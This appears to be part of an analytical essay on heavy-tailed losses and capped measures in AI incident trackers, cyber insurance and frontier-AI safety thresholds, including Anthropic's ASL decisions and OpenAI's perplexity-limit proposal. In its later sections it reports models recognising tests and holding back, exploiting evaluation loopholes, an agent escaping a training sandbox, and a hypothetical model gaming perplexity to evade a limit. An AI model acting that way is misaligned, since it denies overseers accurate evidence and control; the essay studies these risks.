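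The index compares the number of incidents at each grade and does not measure a heavy tail, so the caution matters more than the ranking. The index is highest when all incidents have the same grade. The formula would give 0.462 if every incident were at grade 1 on all three pathways, and the same value if every incident were at grade 5. Environmental harm scores 0.461 because MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists only one incident with a direct environmental grade above 1.

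A second measure, from *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), does rise as incidents move to higher grades. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last, the reverse of the other ranking.

Neither measure can give a tail index. At most 332 of the 1,498 incidents had a direct financial grade above 1, and 10 of those, about one in 33, had grade 5. Under a power law, the tail index implied by that share depends on how many times larger a loss must be to reach grade 5 than to reach grade 2. The same counts give an index of 1.5 and a finite mean if the loss must be ten times larger, but an index of 0.5 and an infinite mean if it must be a thousand times larger.

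If each grade had dollar limits, the counts would form a coarse histogram, and a statistician could use it to estimate a power law's index, provided that losses followed a power law. Under MIT FutureTech's limits, grade 5 starts at ten million times the dollar loss where grade 2 starts, which would give an index of about 0.2. Those limits would also mean that ten AI incidents had each directly cost more than $100 billion. That is implausible, so the tracker's grades probably start at lower amounts, or the model graded some incidents too high.

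Grading errors matter most for the grades with the fewest incidents. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's grade differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 1% of the incidents that deserved less, it would add about 15 false cases to a grade that contains only ten. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the current version agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but has not yet published the study.

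Human graders also struggle with sparse reports. *CSETv0*, an earlier set of human grades from the AI Incident Database, lists 6 incidents as severe and 16 as unclear. If half of the unclear incidents were severe, the number of severe incidents would rise from 6 to 14.

### Losses in dollars

Financial losses can distinguish incidents that share a grade. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a scam that used general-purpose AI to steal $25.6 million. On MIT FutureTech's scale, the scam would get a 3, the same grade as a $1 million loss.

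Insurers need dollar amounts to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI incidents are becoming rarer per use while the worst ones are becoming more expensive. For the first claim, they built an incident index from incident databases, company disclosures and lawsuits, and a usage index from message counts, spending and other measures. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year and the usage index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% in two years. The result held when they left out one or two components, but they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions.

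Trout and colleagues cite a series of cases as evidence that losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, alleging that false statements from Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed wrongful-death suits, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. They also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of insured firms at once.

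They conclude from this that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if insurers and developers do little to control the largest risks. This is a forecast, and they do not fit a distribution to any losses.

Growing record losses are weak evidence that the distribution has changed, because more incidents produce larger records even from an unchanged distribution. When the number of incidents quadruples, as it did in the index over two years, the typical largest loss under a power law with tail index α grows by a factor of 4^(1/α). That factor is 1.6 when α is 3, 4 when α is 1 and about 7 when α is 0.7. The cases are also a selection, and some of the amounts are what plaintiffs claim or might win. The point about shared suppliers is stronger, because it explains why many losses could happen together.

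Total harm can rise while the rate per use falls. The number of incidents still doubled each year, so total losses would have doubled too if the average loss had stayed the same.

### Fitted distributions for cyber losses

Cyber insurance has a longer record than AI insurance. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean. The paper also reports indices from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, such as fraud and failed systems, across eight lines of business. Six of the eight were below 1, but only two significantly so.

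A single index may also blend several kinds of loss. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to large cyber losses and lets its shape vary with the company and the type of event.

The most recent fit focuses on events that hit several organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150, which accounted for over 5,000 claims. Four met their definition of a catastrophe, an event with economic losses of at least $1 billion. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors.

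Henderson and colleagues counted victims instead of using the dollar amounts in the claims, partly because insurers pay nothing below a policy's deductible and cap payments at its limit. They gave more weight to claims from years with fewer claims.

The density exponent was 1.74, which gives a tail index of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. The data passed a plausibility test for a power law. A log-normal distribution and a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly so. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

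They then extended the curve beyond the largest event, the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit. They estimated that an event 100 times that size would happen once every 206 years on average and cost about $200 billion. The 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, so it is little more than a guess.

Averaging the waiting times also makes the event look too rare. Suppose half of the fitted curves give a wait of 50 years and the other half give 350. The average wait is 200 years, but the average annual chance is 1.1%, or once in 88 years. An insurer has to hold capital against the annual chance.

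The dollar figure assumes that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims. If they do, total losses have the same tail index as the number of victims, as with other sums of capped harms. But Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per stolen record falls as breaches get larger. If total losses grew like the number of victims to the power 0.7, their tail index would be 1.06 and their mean would be finite.

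The fit predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years. If MOVEit is valued at $1 billion, a list of past catastrophes contains nine such events in the 28 years from 1998, though most of the losses on that list date from 2004 or earlier. Only one event since 2005 was ten times larger than the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world and caused a $1.7 billion loss. Henderson and colleagues find their estimate plausible given these comparisons, but the result depends heavily on the period and on one loss figure.

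That figure is disputed. Trout and colleagues put the CrowdStrike outage's losses in the United States alone at tens of billions of dollars, more than ten times as much. A dollar scale has no upper limit, but an error of that size in the largest events can considerably change a fitted tail.

### Reasons harm might level off

These extrapolations assume that larger events follow the same pattern as smaller ones. Harm might instead level off because defenders react, physical damage needs machines and materials as well as software, or organisations adopt AI slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which spreads only as fast as people and institutions can change.

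Henderson and colleagues think their own power law may be too pessimistic for a related reason. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet been infected heard about the victims and switched off their computers. They also cite a comparison of 61 Covid-19 models, in which a simple model that accounted for people becoming more careful as deaths rose outperformed almost all the models that did not.

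Such reactions can make a tail thinner, as faster detection did in the earlier example of a growing attack, but only if the event lasts long enough for people to respond. Slow adoption is a weaker limit because it delays harm without capping it, and usage that grows by 350% a year is not obviously slow. Physical bottlenecks can cap some harms, such as damage to factories, but they do little to limit fraud or data theft.

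The number of recorded software flaws is a partial test of whether attackers face a bottleneck. In mid-2026, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* described a forecast of about 66,000 for the year, 46% above the original, and attributed the rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting.

Figures for the first half of 2026 suggest a bottleneck between finding flaws and exploiting them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws grew by 45%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the exploited share at 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely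 than others to be exploited.

If the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stayed at 1.4% while recorded flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws would double too. Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with the growth in recorded flaws, because flaws are often exploited months or years after they are published.

Even a falling share would not show how large the worst attack could be, because the count gives a flaw that attackers used once the same weight as the one behind the MOVEit thefts, the largest event in Henderson's data. If damage per flaw has a heavy tail, a few flaws cause most of the total damage, and they are too few to affect the share.

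### Missing reports and a short record

Underreporting is so common that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Insurance claims will not easily supply the missing incidents. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that were not priced for AI, so many claims may never be labeled as AI-related. The MIT tracker also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

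Missing reports can change the apparent tail of losses as well as their total. Suppose losses have a tail index of 1.5, and the chance that a loss is reported grows with the square root of its size. The reported losses then have an index of 1, up to the size at which every loss gets reported, so the tail looks heavier than it is. If companies settle their largest losses in private, the tail looks lighter than it is.

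Some incident records don't include a size. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) assigns a fixed total to each year's breaches of undisclosed size. It checks that total using 1,062 such breaches, which would add up to about 407,000 records at the median size of an accidental breach (383 records) and 3.3 million at the median size of a malicious one (3,141 records). The study calls its approach conservative, and both totals would be too low if even one undisclosed breach involved ten million records.

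The record is also short, which complete reporting would not fix. An event that happens on average once in 206 years has a 98% chance of being absent from a five-year record. If it happens on average once in 50 years, the chance is still 90%. Five years without such an event therefore do little to distinguish between the two rates.

The record for AI is even shorter, and exposure is changing quickly. If a type of disaster did not occur from 2023 through 2025, its rate could still have been as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. At the growth rate Trout and colleagues estimate, nearly four-fifths of the AI use in those three years took place in 2025, and use in 2026 alone would be about 3.5 times the three-year total.

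## Safety thresholds that rest on capped measures

Capped harm data is a problem only if it reassures someone. Laws and company policies on AI disasters mostly address size by setting a minimum, so that an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than a certain number of people or costs more than a certain sum. Developers then judge how likely a model is to cause such an event. The number of catastrophes is also a capped measure, because an event just above the minimum counts the same as one a thousand times larger.

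### Probability and expected loss

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that researchers often confuse the probability of exceeding a threshold K with the expected loss from events beyond it. Multiplying that probability by K approximates the expected loss only if losses beyond K are rarely much larger than K. Taleb compares the mistake to a health insurance policy that pays one fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness.

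The size of the mistake is the ratio

E(X | X > K) / K

which is the average size of events beyond the threshold, divided by the threshold. For thin tails the ratio tends to 1 as K grows. Suppose death tolls follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. Events above 50 deaths then average 70, and events above 500 average 520, so the ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.04.

For a power law with α above 1, the average event above a threshold is α / (α − 1) times the threshold, however high the threshold is. The same factor gives the average above a cap. At α = 1.5, events above 50 deaths average 150, and events above 500 average 1,500. At α = 1.15, the value in one of Taleb's illustrations, events above 50 deaths average about 383. Taleb concludes that there is no "typical" disaster when a quantity is heavy-tailed, since raising the threshold raises the average in the same proportion.

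Most events above the threshold would be fairly small. Half of those above 50 deaths would kill fewer than 79 people at α = 1.5, and fewer than 91 at α = 1.15. The averages differ much more than these medians because of rare events. One event in 1,000 would kill more than 5,000 people at α = 1.5, compared with one in 200 at α = 1.15. Capping every death toll at 8 billion, roughly the world's population, hardly changes the averages. The average at α = 1.15 falls from 383 to 364.

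Ranking risks by probability can therefore put them in the wrong order. If one kind of attack has a 2% chance each year of killing more than 50 people and a tail index of 1.5, attacks that large cause an expected three deaths a year. Another kind with a 1% chance and a tail index of 1.15 causes an expected 3.8. A safeguard that raised the second index to 1.5, by limiting how far an attack spreads after the 50th death, would prevent about 60% of those 3.8 deaths without changing the probability that an attack kills more than 50 people.

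One advantage of thresholds, as Taleb acknowledges, is that binary forecasts are less sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. A developer with no usable estimate of α may still have a reasonable estimate of the chance of crossing a threshold. But it is a mistake to treat that chance as a measure of the whole risk.

### Minimum sizes in law and company policy

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

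Both definitions set a minimum size for a catastrophe but don't distinguish between sizes above it. An incident with 51 deaths and one with 51 million both exceed the legal minimum. A developer also can't convert an estimate for one definition into an estimate for the other without knowing the shape of the tail. Suppose we count only deaths and take 1,000 as the company's minimum. Then one in 89 of the events above 50 deaths would also exceed 1,000 if α were 1.5, and one in 31 would if α were 1.15.

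The usual defence of capped measures is that a threshold only has to trigger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If every event above a minimum size is intolerable and calls for the same safeguards, estimating its exact size would not change the decision. Japan's tsunami forecasts can stop at "over 10 m" for the same reason.

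This defence is sound as long as developers add the safeguards whenever they are in doubt. It is weaker when a developer goes without them because it judges the chance of crossing the threshold to be low enough. How low that chance must be depends on how much harm could follow. A one-in-1,000 chance of an event that averages 150 deaths should not lead to the same decision as a one-in-1,000 chance of one that averages 150,000.

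The tests behind these decisions rarely measure the size of the harm either. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates. The test leaves out the weapon and the response to it, which determine whether a successful attack would kill ten people or ten million.

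### After the tests saturated

Anthropic has tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which require stricter protections at higher levels. By February 2026, it could no longer use its tests to show that a new model was below the fourth level. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a blog post, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic wrote that its saturated automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

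A perfect score on a test of dangerous ability is a warning, and Anthropic treated such a score as a loss of evidence. At least one of the measures had no ceiling. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that an experimental setup for Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold, where a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work. That result showed how far the model had passed the threshold, but it did not settle whether the model could do a researcher's job.

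METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

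The survey therefore replaced one saturated measure with another. Respondents who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as those who put it at 45%, yet Anthropic used the answers to support a claim that the risk of catastrophe was "very low". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

Five respondents initially gave higher answers. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the results downward. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule ASL-4 in or out.

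METR also raises an objection similar to Taleb's. The survey asked about full replacement, a yes-or-no event, while the danger comes from how much AI speeds up research, which is a matter of degree. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, research could accelerate enormously without being fully automated.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, in the months after release, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, which makes METR's criticism more credible than its agreement.

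The months of public use are better evidence about whether a model can do a researcher's job than about whether it could cause a rare disaster, because the ability to do that job would show up constantly in ordinary work.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic had planned to be more cautious and expected to treat later models as ASL-4 for autonomy in practice. It did so only in part with Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 protections plus a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists that report as published on 10 February. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi accepts the decision to release the model at ASL-3 but thinks the system for making such decisions has broken down, and adds that other companies' systems are worse.

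Anthropic's policy from February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that rule capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview saturated many of the tests, and Anthropic used judgement to conclude that catastrophic risks remained low. Unlike a threshold, an overall assessment can take account of the size of a harm as well as its probability. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because no particular score would have changed the conclusion.

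Some later system cards base their conclusions on comparisons with other models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 found the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

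A newer model can be compared with an older one even when both exceed the ceiling of any single test, as long as another measure can still rank them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes one candidate, an index in which Anthropic combines internal and external benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. But any mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the newer one. A model can also be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous field, and it can do more total harm than an equally capable model if more people use it.

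Harder tests are the remaining option, and METR's longer tasks show that evaluators can build them. But a new test may not stay useful for long, because scores can go from the minimum to the maximum in a single model release, as with a cyber range that one model always fails and the next always beats.

People are more tempted to take comfort from a top score when it measures safety. *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model handled 99.78% of clearly harmful requests properly, calls the test saturated and says that the "real test" is now how often the model refuses harmless requests. Such refusals had risen to 0.23%, from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Shifting attention to harmless requests makes sense if the failures on the other 0.22% of harmful requests are minor and scattered, but the score would be the same if they all came from a few prompts that reliably produced the worst material.

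### Gaps that longer tests would not close

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, warns that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

A model that recognises a test and holds back gets a low score, which looks reassuring. This problem differs from a ceiling because adding harder questions would not reveal what the model can do. It is in that respect more serious than saturation, which is at least visible in scores near 100%.

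Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most such commitments remain voluntary. The evidence on harm is thinner still. Bengio and colleagues find AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail well documented, but say that systematic data on their frequency and severity remains limited.

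Careless reading of scores is easier to find in research papers than in safety decisions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban advise against merging capability, resistance to attack and company disclosure into one safety score, because it could rise when a company published more documents, even if the model's behaviour under attack stayed the same.

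### Limits measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not run out of questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

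*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors. Pachocki published OpenAI's results to encourage other companies to adopt the metric. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.7.

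OpenAI proposes that developers agree on training limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. In it, Pachocki admits to not knowing what the new capabilities will be.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. The company paused because an AI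 agent had escaped from a training sandbox, not because of a score on any scale.

Perplexity does have a lower bound. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss below some positive value. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists this "unknown floor" among the proposal's difficulties. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 19% of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.4, but 44% if it were 0.6. As with a benchmark whose highest attainable score is uncertain, the remaining distance matters most near the limit, but nobody can measure it.

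Loss can also stay flat well above its floor while models become more capable. Companies first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives an index of 149 for o3, which has roughly the same loss.

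thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Capability rose greatly in that time, so by any ordinary standard the instrument had saturated, although it had plenty of room left. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress that followed until late 2025.

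In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the leading open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' models, and a real cap would give developers a stronger reason to improve everything other than perplexity. Kaplan expects developers to expand reinforcement learning and warns that this may be more dangerous.

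Losses are also hard to compare across companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens in its own way. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 10, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any shared limit. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a common test set. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the effect of token size.

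Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would stay under any capability limit based on perplexity. A subtler change would be enough. Adding 14 to the loss on one token in 200 raises the average loss by 0.07, the whole difference between 0.69 and 0.76. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to reveal hidden capabilities.

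Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard over time. Apart from manipulation, they worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. Those methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump in capability when the limit was lifted.

A perplexity limit has to be defended in the same way as a minimum death toll, on the grounds that it only has to trigger safeguards. This defence works only if the limit is set cautiously. Thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, so nobody can yet say whether a limit of 0.70 would be early or late. Using perplexity avoids the crowding of scores at 100%, but replaces that problem with uncertainty about how loss relates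 to ability, and how ability relates to harm is as unknown as before.

Kaplan's reply also calls for placing outside evaluators within the companies, according to The Rupture Brief. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer to what people fear than a prediction score. But the share of research done by AI cannot exceed 100%, and a company that reached 100% could still be doubling its research speed every few months.
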